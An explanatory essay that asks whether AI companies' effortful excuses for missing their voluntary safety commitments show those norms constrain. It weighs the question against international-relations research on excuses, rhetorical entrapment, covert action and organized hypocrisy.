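# Does effortful justification of norm violations show that AI norms constrain?

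## What would it mean for an AI safety norm to constrain?

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how the companies and states that build powerful AI systems should behave. For example, they may be expected to test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to publish the test results. Many of these norms rest on commitments, which are public statements by an actor that it will or will not do something, whether or not the law enforces them. Companies and states sometimes depart from their commitments, and they often explain why. Scholars of international relations, who study how states deal with one another, have long asked why governments break rules they claim to support and what their explanations reveal.

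For example, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Two years earlier, it had promised to publish such reports for major new models. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published one a week later, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the exchange.

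Google offered a reason instead of replying that it publishes what it likes. Some scholars infer from replies like this that the norm must have force, because nobody works to excuse breaking a rule that has no hold on anyone. On this view, the more effort an actor puts into explaining a violation, the more force the norm has. Other scholars see in the same effort organized hypocrisy, a stable condition in which actors widely endorse a norm and often violate it. They disagree partly because "force" can mean at least three things.

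### Recognition, cost and conduct

Saying that an AI safety norm constrains can mean three things. It can mean that audiences recognise the norm, in that they know about it and expect compliance. It can mean that violating the norm harms the violator, who loses customers, staff, or the goodwill of governments. Or it can mean that the actor behaves differently from how it would have without the norm. This third meaning, behavioural constraint, is what most people want to know about when they ask whether AI companies' promises are worth anything.

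An excuse is good evidence that the speaker recognises a norm. A spokesperson who calls a report "forthcoming" assumes that the listener thinks there ought to be one. But this is evidence of what the speaker believes about the audience, and the speaker may privately think the norm silly. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. *Norms and Norm Contestation* (Orchard and Wiener, 2023) distinguishes a norm as a standard of normal behaviour from a norm as a moral principle that people ought to apply. Journalists may think that every developer ought to publish on release day while predicting that most will be late, and an excuse would still make sense in that situation.

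An outsider can learn less about cost from an excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model on schedule without its report is worth 10 more to a company than waiting. If the company said nothing, it would lose 12 in trust. An excuse takes effort worth 1 and reduces that loss to 4. The company releases the model with an excuse and comes out 5 ahead. Without an excuse it would have waited, since 10 is less than 12. Now suppose instead that the company would lose only 2 by saying nothing, and that an excuse, for the same effort, removes the whole loss. The company again releases the model with an excuse and comes out 9 ahead, but it would have come out 8 ahead by releasing the model and saying nothing.

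From outside, a case where the norm would have stopped the release without the excuse looks the same as one where the company would have gone ahead anyway. If the company calculates in this way, the excuse does show that the damage it averts outweighs the effort of making it. That minimum is very low if a press officer wrote the excuse in ten minutes. It rises with the effort involved, which is why effort matters to the argument. But since the company went ahead, the remaining damage and the effort of making the excuse must together have been outweighed by the gain.

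An excuse is weakest as evidence that a norm constrains conduct. The actor has not done what the norm required, so the excuse alone counts, if anything, against constraint. The norm may still have constrained the actor in other ways. The company may have complied on ten other occasions, or published late when it would otherwise never have published. A norm may also restrict an actor's means without changing its ends. *Norms, Norm Violations, and IR Theory* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) gives the example of the United States, which pursues the defeat of terrorism as its interests dictate while norms still govern, to some extent, the kinds of force it may use. A safety norm might likewise change the safeguards that accompany a model but not its release date. In all these cases, though, the evidence comes from comparing what the actor did with what it would otherwise have done, and the excuse adds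 little to that comparison.

Keeping a promise does not prove constraint either. A company that promises to test its products may have meant to test them anyway. Screening is the possibility that those who sign a commitment already planned to behave that way. A company can also engage in ritual compliance, producing the documents, words and procedures a norm calls for without changing its conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that signatories publish reports on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without it. Better evidence would be a company giving up something it plainly wanted. OpenAI at least did something of this kind in September 2026, when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI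 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### What the companies promised

Whether a company has broken a commitment, and what excuses it can offer, depends heavily on the commitment's wording. Three sets of commitments matter most.

The earliest dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to red-teaming (having people attack a system to find out what harm it can do), working towards sharing information about risks, and guarding unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, research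 risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. The remaining commitment, which is at issue in the Gemini case, is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results.

For the July signatories, "within scope" meant models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues point out that for the September group, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The September wording could therefore cover a strong model that trails a rival's, which the July wording would not. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them. Some of the promises also coincide with the companies'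 self-interest, so keeping them is weak evidence of constraint. The signatories state that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", and they undertake to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which a sensible firm would do anyway.

The second set came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These go further, since each company undertakes to assess the risks of its frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and it commits not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation would be enough. It also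 promises to be public about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

The Seoul signatories also accept that their approaches may change, and they promise to publish their reasons when that happens. A company that explains a change of approach is therefore, to that extent, complying. An observer who treats the explanation as a sign of guilt, or of respect for some deeper norm, has to allow for the company's prior agreement to provide one.

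The Seoul companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards, typically through if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, and should probably stop further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire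 is near. If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on them. The commitments require real safeguards soon if the models arrive soon, and people who think the models are far off expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. That count is already dated, because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy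 Version 3.4* (2026), centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports. Anthropic made clear in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, but that freedom is much harder to violate than a promise to pause.

### Ways to answer a charge of violation

An actor that has broken a commitment, or that others accuse of breaking one, has roughly six courses open to it.

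- It can deny the breach. When 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, the company replied that it was fulfilling them, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported.
- It can keep the conduct secret, so that nobody makes the charge.
- It can claim an exception: the rule stands, but this case lies outside it. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for its GPT-4.1 model on the ground that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".
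- It can reinterpret the rule, granting that it applies and arguing that it requires less than the critics think. The lawmakers saw the opening here. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gains access to a model, which would stop a company from treating a public "preview" as something short of release.
- It can reject the rule openly, as a bad rule or one whose time has passed.
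- It can stay silent. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies, six organisations that had agreed to the Seoul commitments appear as not yet having published a framework. If such a company offers no reason either, there is no excuse to interpret.

Scholars call claims of exception and reinterpretation applicatory contestation, in which the speaker accepts the norm but disputes whether or how it applies to the case. They call open rejection justificatory contestation, in which the speaker disputes that the norm itself is right or should continue. The inference that excuses show a norm has force rests on denial, exception and reinterpretation, because none of them challenges the rule itself. Open rejection gives it weaker support. A company might spend months making a careful public case against a rule, which would take more effort than any excuse, but that effort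 would show only that the rule had enough standing to be worth attacking. Silence is weaker evidence still, because it has two opposite explanations. Nobody may expect compliance, so there is nothing to explain, or expectations may be so strong that the company's lawyers fear any explanation would amount to a confession.

Actors sometimes claim an exception or reinterpret a norm because they understand it differently, not as a pretext, a justification that is not their real reason. Orchard and Wiener give an example from 2008, when Myanmar's government restricted foreign aid after a cyclone. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the UN Security Council authorise help without the government's consent. He appealed to the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine about when outsiders should act to protect a population. Other governments widely rejected this, and the UN's own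 adviser called it a misapplication. Yet Kouchner's reading matched the way France had thought about human protection since the 1980s. Terms as loose as "frontier" and "deployment" leave room for both honest disagreement of this sort and pretexts that look just like it.

Some replies combine several of these courses. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) posted a note, still on its policy page, admitting that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own framework. It wrote that the extra time had produced better evaluations, and the new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic thus admitted the breach, excused it, and changed the rule so that the same delay would not need an excuse next time. Rewriting a rule in public brings a company's rules and conduct into line by changing the rules. GovAI, a research organisation,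 considered the much larger 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and judged honesty about constraints better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What counts as effort

If excuses that take more effort raise the minimum burden of violating a norm, someone has to measure that effort. Length is an obvious but poor measure. Anthropic wrote a paragraph explaining a three-day delay, while Google answered questions about a missing report with a few lines of email. If length tracked the force of the norm, Anthropic's smaller lapse would have violated the stronger norm. More likely, the two companies have different habits, and Anthropic was volunteering a review of its own record while Google was answering a reporter. Companies that sell language models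 can also produce any number of pages with almost no effort.

A detailed justification is better, because a specific claim can turn out to be false and embarrass whoever made it. Anthropic named the deadline, the overrun and the prompting techniques its evaluators had left out, while Google's spokesperson named categories of testing but gave no results. But companies can legitimately withhold some details under the Seoul wording, which exempts information that would increase risk. A very full account of a trivial lapse can also draw attention away from a serious one.

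Legal work is expensive, so it could be evidence that a norm constrains a company, but it is hard to tell why the company paid for it. Lawyers who vet a statement about a voluntary commitment may be worried that customers or investors could sue over misleading claims. In that case, their effort reflects the force of the law and is little evidence that the norm constrains. Outsiders also rarely see this work.

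Senior people have little time to spare, so a justification that a chief executive writes and defends in person probably means more than one from the press office. But executives talk about safety for many reasons, including to influence legislation or recruit researchers, and they may sign a justification that someone else spent the time writing. As with the other measures, an observer needs a baseline, such as how much effort the same company puts into explaining a delayed product or a price rise, where no safety norm is at stake.

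Concealment may be the most telling kind of effort, since an actor that hides what it did presumably expects someone to object. It is also the hardest kind for outsiders to measure. They learn about concealment only when it fails, so the known cases are those that were handled clumsily or that an insider revealed. AI companies also routinely keep secrets from competitors about matters that no safety norm covers.

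## Why do scholars treat excuses as evidence that a norm has force?

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, stated this argument clearly in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It held that a government confirms a rule when it seems to break the rule but defends itself by appealing to the rule's own exceptions.

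The case goes back to July 1979, when the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, overthrew President Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. The United States at first gave the new government aid, then cut it off in early 1981 over reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It then trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan waters. Nicaragua sued that April. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point and took no further part. Its legal justification was collective self-defence, as it claimed to be helping Nicaragua's neighbours resist an armed attack.

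The Court needed its point about excuses because it could not apply treaties such as the UN Charter in this dispute. The United States had accepted its jurisdiction with a reservation that ruled them out. The judges had to rely on customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires it. Both governments agreed that the law forbade the use of force, but the Court held that practice had to confirm such declarations. Yet states attack one another and back rebels in one another's countries fairly often. If every such act counted as practice against the rule, there might be no customary rule for the United States to have broken.

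Under paragraph 186 of the judgment, a customary rule can exist even if states do not follow it perfectly, as long as their conduct is generally consistent with it and they generally treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a state defends an apparent breach by citing an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception covers the case.

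The judges then looked at the reasons states had given for intervening. American officials had sometimes justified interventions by pointing to a foreign government's ideology or armaments, but the Court treated these as statements of policy. The United States' only legal justification was self-defence, so it had not claimed a new right to help a deserving opposition overthrow its government. The Court found that the rule against intervention still applied and that the United States had violated it. The judges held that giving weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and El Salvador had publicly declared itself the victim of one only in August 1984, years after the American operations began. The United States had also never reported its actions to the UN Security Council, as the Charter requires when states act in self-defence, although it had itself argued in the Council that failing to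 report contradicted a claim of self-defence.

The Court doubted whether the United States believed its own excuse, but still counted the excuse as support for the rule, because the judges were asking whether the rule existed and even a pretext is a public admission that it applies. Paragraph 186 therefore concerns only recognition of the rule, and that recognition had not kept the United States from mining the ports.

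The paragraph also limits the role of excuses, because its first condition is that states mostly comply with the rule. If nearly every government invaded its neighbours and claimed self-defence, the rule would fail that condition however good the excuses were. Anyone applying the Court's reasoning to AI companies would first have to show that most of them publish their safety reports on time, and only then count the excuses of those that do not.

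### Why violations alone do not refute a norm

Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International organization*, made a broader version of the argument in the same year. The political scientists objected to colleagues who studied norms as if they were laws of nature. One clear exception can refute a law of nature, but drunk drivers do not refute the law against drunk driving, even if half the population drives drunk. Whether a norm survives depends heavily on how the community judges and responds to violations. They therefore regarded states' justifications, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt as essential evidence, along with other states' reactions to them. They thought this evidence might show the strength of a set of international rules better than conduct does.

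Kratochwil and Ruggie give the example of France in 1968. After the strikes and unrest that May, the French government restricted imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". The members of GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, gave it both, although neither the facts nor GATT law supported the French measures. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the governments still shared an understanding of acceptable behaviour, because France had asked for indulgence and its partners had treated it as theirs to grant. Other scholars saw the episode as cynicism and as a sign that respect for the trade rules was eroding.

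The partners' reaction makes this better evidence than an excuse alone. A government can easily write an excuse, but its partners must decide whether to accept it, and they would have little reason to ask for one if they thought the rule no longer had force. Still, their leniency is ambiguous. They may have forgiven France because they valued the trade system and trusted France to return to it, or because each expected to want the same favour later. It would help to know whether they would have rejected a worse excuse, and whether France lifted the restrictions when its emergency ended.

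Kratochwil and Ruggie accepted part of this difficulty. They acknowledged that powerful states can influence such exchanges and that speakers can manipulate what they say, and they recommended treating words as judiciously as any other evidence. They also allowed that conduct alone would be enough to explain a case where noncompliance was widespread, persistent and unexcused. This concession doesn't cover noncompliance that is widespread, persistent and well excused, which Stephen Krasner and other sceptics call organized hypocrisy.

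The drunk-driving example also does not show how many people the law keeps from driving drunk. Kratochwil and Ruggie resist testing norms by comparing conduct with and without them, because they think norms guide and justify behaviour rather than cause it the way a bullet causes death. But if a norm guides behaviour at all, some people would have acted differently without it, and it is reasonable to ask how many.

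### How an excuse can bind the person who makes it

An excuse might also affect what an actor does next. A government that defends a breach by appealing to a rule has publicly accepted the rule, and its critics can quote that defense later. If this makes the next breach harder, even an insincere excuse could constrain the government that made it.

The political theorist Jon Elster described one way this could happen, which he called the civilizing force of hypocrisy. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) takes its examples mostly from assemblies that wrote constitutions, including those of Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789 to 1791. Elster distinguishes bargaining, where delegates exchange threats and promises, from arguing, where they give reasons meant to persuade anyone. A delegate who argues in public has to present what is good for him as good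 for everyone, and doing so can change what he demands.

Suppose a delegate who owns land wants only landowners to vote. He might argue that voters should have a stake in the country's prosperity. If this principle fit his own interests perfectly, the other delegates would recognize it as self-serving, so he may have to let rich merchants vote too in order to seem sincere. At a later session, someone may point out that tenant farmers also have such a stake. He must then either abandon the principle and look like a fraud, or keep it and accept votes for tenant farmers, whom he had wanted to exclude.

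This works only if the landowner has few principles to choose from and someone remembers what he said. If he has many, he can pick one that suits him and is unlikely to cause trouble later. In wage bargaining, for example, almost any group can find a norm of fairness that supports the raise it wants. Still, there is good evidence that politicians take the risk of being bound by their own words seriously. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia met behind closed doors, and James Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to stick to their first positions. Madison thought secrecy had made the constitution possible, so he did not think being bound in this way was always good.

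The eastern enlargement of the European Union is a much larger case. After communist rule collapsed in 1989, countries including Poland and Hungary wanted to join what was then the European Community. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001) divides the existing members into "drivers", who wanted an early commitment to admit them, and "brakemen", who wanted to put it off. Of the twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany were drivers. The brakemen had strong material reasons to delay. About 80 per cent of the Community's budget went on farm support and aid to poorer regions, and the applicants were poor and heavily agricultural. Estimates suggested that admitting them without reform would require the budget to grow by between a fifth and two-thirds. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France feared that the new members would side with Germany.

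The applicants could not force the EU to admit them. Most of them did between 40 and 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of the members' external trade on average. In December 1991 the first applicants concluded agreements that gave them freer trade but no promise of membership, and the Community still protected farming, textiles, coal, iron and steel, where the applicants were competitive. Schimmelfennig argues that if interests and bargaining power had decided the outcome, the process would have stopped at these agreements. But in June 1993 the member states' leaders agreed that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 the EU began detailed negotiations with five of them.

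Schimmelfennig's explanation is rhetorical entrapment, in which an actor that has publicly argued from a principle comes under pressure to act on it. The Community had always justified itself as a union of Europe's liberal democracies, and its treaty let any European state apply. The applicants and the drivers kept contrasting these statements with the Community's reluctance. The brakemen could still delay by putting other business first or, as France's President Mitterrand did, by proposing a looser "European Confederation" as an alternative. But they could not openly say that a democracy that met the conditions should stay out so that Spain could keep its subsidies, because that would have damaged their credibility as members.

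Schimmelfennig argues by elimination. He finds no change in the members' material incentives and no new leverage for the applicants. Nor had anyone bought off the brakemen, since negotiations opened before the members had settled the reforms that would determine who paid. That leaves the arguments themselves as the likely cause, unless he has overlooked another one. The wars in Yugoslavia, for example, may have convinced some governments that leaving the east out would do them more harm in the long run. But Schimmelfennig notes that the least stable countries were last in line, which is odd if the EU was expanding mainly to promote stability.

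Later events largely support him. Eight of the ten associated countries joined in 2004 and the other two in 2007. The old members still protected themselves through the terms of entry. Most restricted the entry of workers from the new member states for several years, and farmers in those states at first received only a quarter of the direct payments that farmers elsewhere got. The applicants seem to have been admitted because of what the brakemen had said earlier, though self-interest did much to shape the terms.

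Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has since tried the same approach. His country applied to join the EU five days after Russia's invasion began in 2022, and Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes how he invoked the EU's own values to get past obstacles. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) found strong support for Schimmelfennig's theory in recent enlargement decisions, and warned that populist and non-liberal forces make it more important to specify when the theory applies. Critics can use a government's own words to pressure it only if it cares about looking consistent to them, so this is much harder to do to a leader whose voters cheer when he defies the EU.

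Human rights scholars describe a similar process in governments that start out far more hostile to the norm. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set out their "spiral model" in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). A government begins by repressing its people, and when foreign critics complain, it replies that its conduct is none of their business. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink treat even this denial as a sign of progress, since a government under no pressure would not bother to reply. The government then makes small tactical concessions, such as freeing some prisoners, to regain foreign aid or stop the criticism, without intending to change.

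These gestures can still have consequences. Freed prisoners can organise, and local activists gain room to work and contacts abroad. Once the government has begun to answer critics in the language of rights, it finds it harder to go back to saying that rights do not apply. It may then ratify treaties and change its laws, and eventually its conduct. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, points out that this model and most similar ones rest on an assumed aversion to hypocrisy, and that publicly shaming governments improves their behaviour under certain conditions.

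A government can also stop at tactical concessions. It can trade small gestures for aid indefinitely, or crack down when the opposition becomes dangerous. At that stage, observers cannot easily tell whether a government is moving toward reform or only complying ritually, because in both cases it releases a few prisoners and talks about rights. Progress in the model also depends largely on activists using the room to act that the concessions give them. In a 2013 sequel, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, the same scholars placed more emphasis on the conditions for moving from commitment to compliance, such as whether the government actually controls its territory.

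### What leaders gave up to look compliant

Michael Poznansky's research on covert action is some of the strongest behavioural evidence because it looks at what leaders did as well as what they said. *In the shadow of international law* (Poznansky, 2020) argues that leaders who want to overthrow a foreign government sometimes do it secretly because of the rule against intervening in other states' affairs, which the International Court of Justice applied in the Nicaragua case. Leaders act openly when they can claim a legal exemption, such as self-defence or an invitation, and secretly when they can't, so that they still appear to comply. In an interview for the Cato Institute's *Covert Action International Law*, Poznansky discussed the "hypocrisy costs" of frequently violating the rule.

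He compares four American interventions in Latin America and the Caribbean during the Cold War. The table also lists the Soviet and Cuban presence in each country, because fear of a wider war is another obvious reason for secrecy.

| Target | Form | Legal ground for acting openly | Soviet or Cuban presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1961 | Covert: an invasion by exiles whom the CIA had trained | None | Close ties with the Soviet Union |
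| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Open: more than 20,000 troops | Protecting US citizens, then approval from the Organization of American States | No Soviet or Cuban forces |
| Chile, 1970–73 | Covert: money for opposition groups and contacts with coup plotters | None | No Soviet or Cuban forces of any size |
| Grenada, 1983 | Open: an invasion | A request from neighbouring states, an invitation from the governor-general, and protecting US students | Several hundred Cubans, mostly construction workers |

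In all four cases, the United States acted openly when it had legal grounds and secretly when it did not. The risk of a wider war does not match these choices, since the United States acted secretly in Chile, where it faced no Soviet or Cuban force, and openly in Grenada, where its soldiers fought Cubans. A review of the book in Responsible Statecraft (2021) concludes that even very cynical leaders felt they had to appear to follow the rules.

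Secrecy made operations riskier, most visibly in Cuba. The CIA first planned to land Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where they could retreat if the landing failed. President Kennedy thought this would look too much like an American invasion, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where swamps blocked the way to the mountains. He also had them reduce the first air strike and cancelled a second one planned for the morning of the landing. About 1,400 exiles went ashore, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. Historians disagree about whether the original plan would have worked, but Kennedy accepted a higher risk of failure to hide the American role, which became public anyway.

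The official record of US policy toward Chile includes the reasoning behind it. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970. That November Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reminded Nixon in a memorandum that he had publicly committed to non-intervention and to respecting free elections. Kissinger warned that acting in ways that *appeared* to violate those principles would therefore have serious consequences. He still favored opposing Allende, and the administration went on funding Allende's opponents in secret. This is a clear example of a leader's own words limiting his choices, and of how much he could still do within those limits.

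Four cases cannot rule out every other explanation. Grenada and the Dominican Republic were small, close to the United States and already in turmoil when American troops arrived. Chile was far away and much larger, and invading it would have been impractical under any legal rule. Leaders also seem able to find exemptions when they need them. The Organization of American States approved a joint force for the Dominican Republic only after US marines had landed. In Nicaragua, the American operations began in secret, and El Salvador publicly requested help only after they had become known. If leaders decide to act openly first and look for an exemption afterwards, the exemption cannot explain their decision.

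Governments can have other reasons for secrecy. ISSF, a forum that reviews research on international security, summarises work by Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They argue that states use covert action partly to show allies and rivals how determined they are, which works only if those states notice. If so, respect for a norm would explain at most why states don't send the message publicly. The Bay of Pigs fits this account poorly, since Kennedy weakened the operation to make it less visible, and weakening an operation is a poor way to show determination.

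Poznansky's evidence is good support for the claim that the rule constrained how the United States intervened. American leaders did something different from what they would probably have done without the rule, and in Cuba they were worse off for it. The evidence does not show that the rule made interventions less frequent. Poznansky compares four cases where the United States had already decided to act against a government or movement, so the comparison leaves out cases where a president would have intervened but stayed out because of the rule.

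The rule could even have made interventions more common. Suppose a president wants to remove ten governments. Without the rule, he invades only three because invasions are expensive. With it, he invades one, but he also builds a secret service to get around the rule, which makes covert operations cheap enough to try against five others. The rule has cut invasions by two-thirds but doubled the total number of interventions. If covert operations were instead difficult and usually failed, he might invade one country, try one covert operation and give up on the rest, so the total would fall from three to two.

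The historical count does not show which of these is closer to the truth. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. That ratio fits the idea that the rule pushed interventions into secrecy, but it also fits the simpler idea that covert operations were cheaper than invasions. To estimate how the rule affected the number of interventions, a historian would need to find plans that officials proposed and presidents rejected because the plans had neither a legal exemption nor a believable cover story.

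## Why do other scholars think excuses show that norms are hollow?

The American presidents who hid their interventions took some account of the rule against intervening, but still broke it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner thinks organized hypocrisy of this kind is common in international politics and can last for generations. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) applies the idea to sovereignty, particularly the principle that no outsider should hold authority inside another state.

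Krasner gives two main reasons why conduct decouples from norms. First, governments endorse norms that conflict. A government that supports both universal human rights and non-intervention will have to violate one of them when a neighbouring government starts killing its own citizens. Second, leaders can ask either what someone in their position ought to do, which political scientists call a logic of appropriateness, or which choice will leave them better off, a logic of consequences. Krasner thinks leaders in international politics usually follow the logic of consequences, because strong states can force weak ones to give way, leaders depend on supporters at home who may not share the norm, and no authority can settle which rule applies.

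Outsiders cannot tell from an excuse alone whether a norm constrained anyone, because the same excuse can have two explanations. A government may have broken one norm in order to keep another, in which case its excuse may be true and the second norm did constrain it. Or a leader may simply have worked out what he could get away with, and the excuse shows only which principle was convenient.

### Poland's promise

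Krasner's cases include the treaties that protected minorities in central and eastern Europe after the First World War. The victors, influenced by President Woodrow Wilson, believed that peace required democracies and democracies required national self-determination. But the new nation states would contain large minorities, who would support these states only if given rights. So the victors made protecting minorities a condition of statehood. Poland had to protect all its inhabitants whatever their nationality, language, race or religion. It had to offer sizeable minorities primary schooling in their own languages and could not hold elections on Saturdays, the Jewish Sabbath.

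These terms violated the principle that states run their internal affairs, and Krasner argues that who had to accept them depended on power. Poland's leaders would have had no state to govern if they had refused. The victors never accepted similar obligations towards the Irish in the United Kingdom or black and Asian people in the United States. Governments repudiated the treaties when it became clear that neither the great powers nor the League of Nations would enforce them. In September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League that his country would stop cooperating with its supervision until every state came under the same system.

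Beck was right that the system was unequal, but it had been just as unequal when Poland signed in 1919. By 1934 nobody was going to make Poland keep its word. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, quotes Krasner's conclusion in his 1999 book on sovereignty that where actors embrace different norms, "clubs can always be trump". Anyone who judged the norm's force by the quality of Beck's argument would have thought the norm strong on the day Poland stopped accepting supervision.

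The case shows that a good excuse can accompany a norm's collapse, but not how often this happens. Krasner concedes that he chose many of his cases because they were violations. To correct for this, he also examined the major peace settlements since 1648 and found that every one breached the principle somewhere. But these breaches need to be compared with all the occasions when governments left one another alone, and Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, objects that Krasner offers no standard for doing so. Philpott also thinks that compliance is too narrow a test, because norms of sovereignty determine who counts as a state. Poland's leaders wanted that status enough to sign the treaty for it. In *Sovereignty* (1999), Krasner himself finds that leaders have usually honoured the rule about which states to recognise while treating the rule against interference as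 much more provisional, which suggests that some norms are much less hollow than others.

### Signs, policies and a town hall

Krasner took the idea of organized hypocrisy from research on more ordinary organisations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why companies, schools and hospitals have so many formal policies and departments when people often ignore them at work. They argued that outsiders expect organisations to have them. A company needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because without them it would look negligent and the state might close the building. Formal policies give an organisation an "account" of its activities that protects it from questions about its conduct. For example, a manager whose plan has failed can produce the economic analysis behind it to show that he acted prudently, even if nobody read or believed the analysis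 at the time.

That is an excuse prepared in advance, and preparing it may take well-paid people years. The effort shows that the organisation knows what outsiders expect, but not that anyone did their job differently.

Formal rules often fit the work badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would get less done, and one that checked carefully whether people followed them would create a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore keep the rules, let staff work around them, and avoid inspecting the results, a lasting separation between rules and practice known as decoupling. They wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value.

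Meyer and Rowan did not regard all this as fraud. They thought employees who display confidence in an organisation also commit themselves to making things work backstage, sometimes in ways the formal rules do not allow. So a decoupled safety policy does not prove that nobody is working on safety. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a later review of decoupling research, extends the concept to organisations that carry out their policies faithfully even though the policies do little for their stated purpose. An AI company could run every test in its safety framework and still learn little about whether its model is dangerous.

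The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson treated talk itself as part of the explanation. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he describes a town he calls Runtown, where voters wanted several large building projects and the council could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school at the top, and promised during the campaign to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they drew up a new list and ranked the school second from last. The next budget left out the school and included four other projects. The town carried out only one of the four, a new town hall.

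The school's supporters had received a campaign promise, and several other groups had received a place on a list or in a budget. Brunsson argues that when an organisation cannot meet every demand, it can satisfy some people with talk, others with formal decisions, and only a few with action. This doesn't require anyone to lie. Some Runtown politicians agreed to decisions in the town's executive and then voted against them in the open council, because they thought the council was for airing disagreements. Similarly, the people who write a company's public explanations may be sincere and have no say over what its engineers do.

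In later work Brunsson went further and argued that talk makes action less likely. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, quote his claim that "Talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". For example, an organisation might set up a council for gender equality. Everyone feels reassured that someone is dealing with the problem, so the organisation can put off acting. If Brunsson is right, an elaborate excuse is a bad sign, since it relieves the pressure that might have changed the organisation's conduct.

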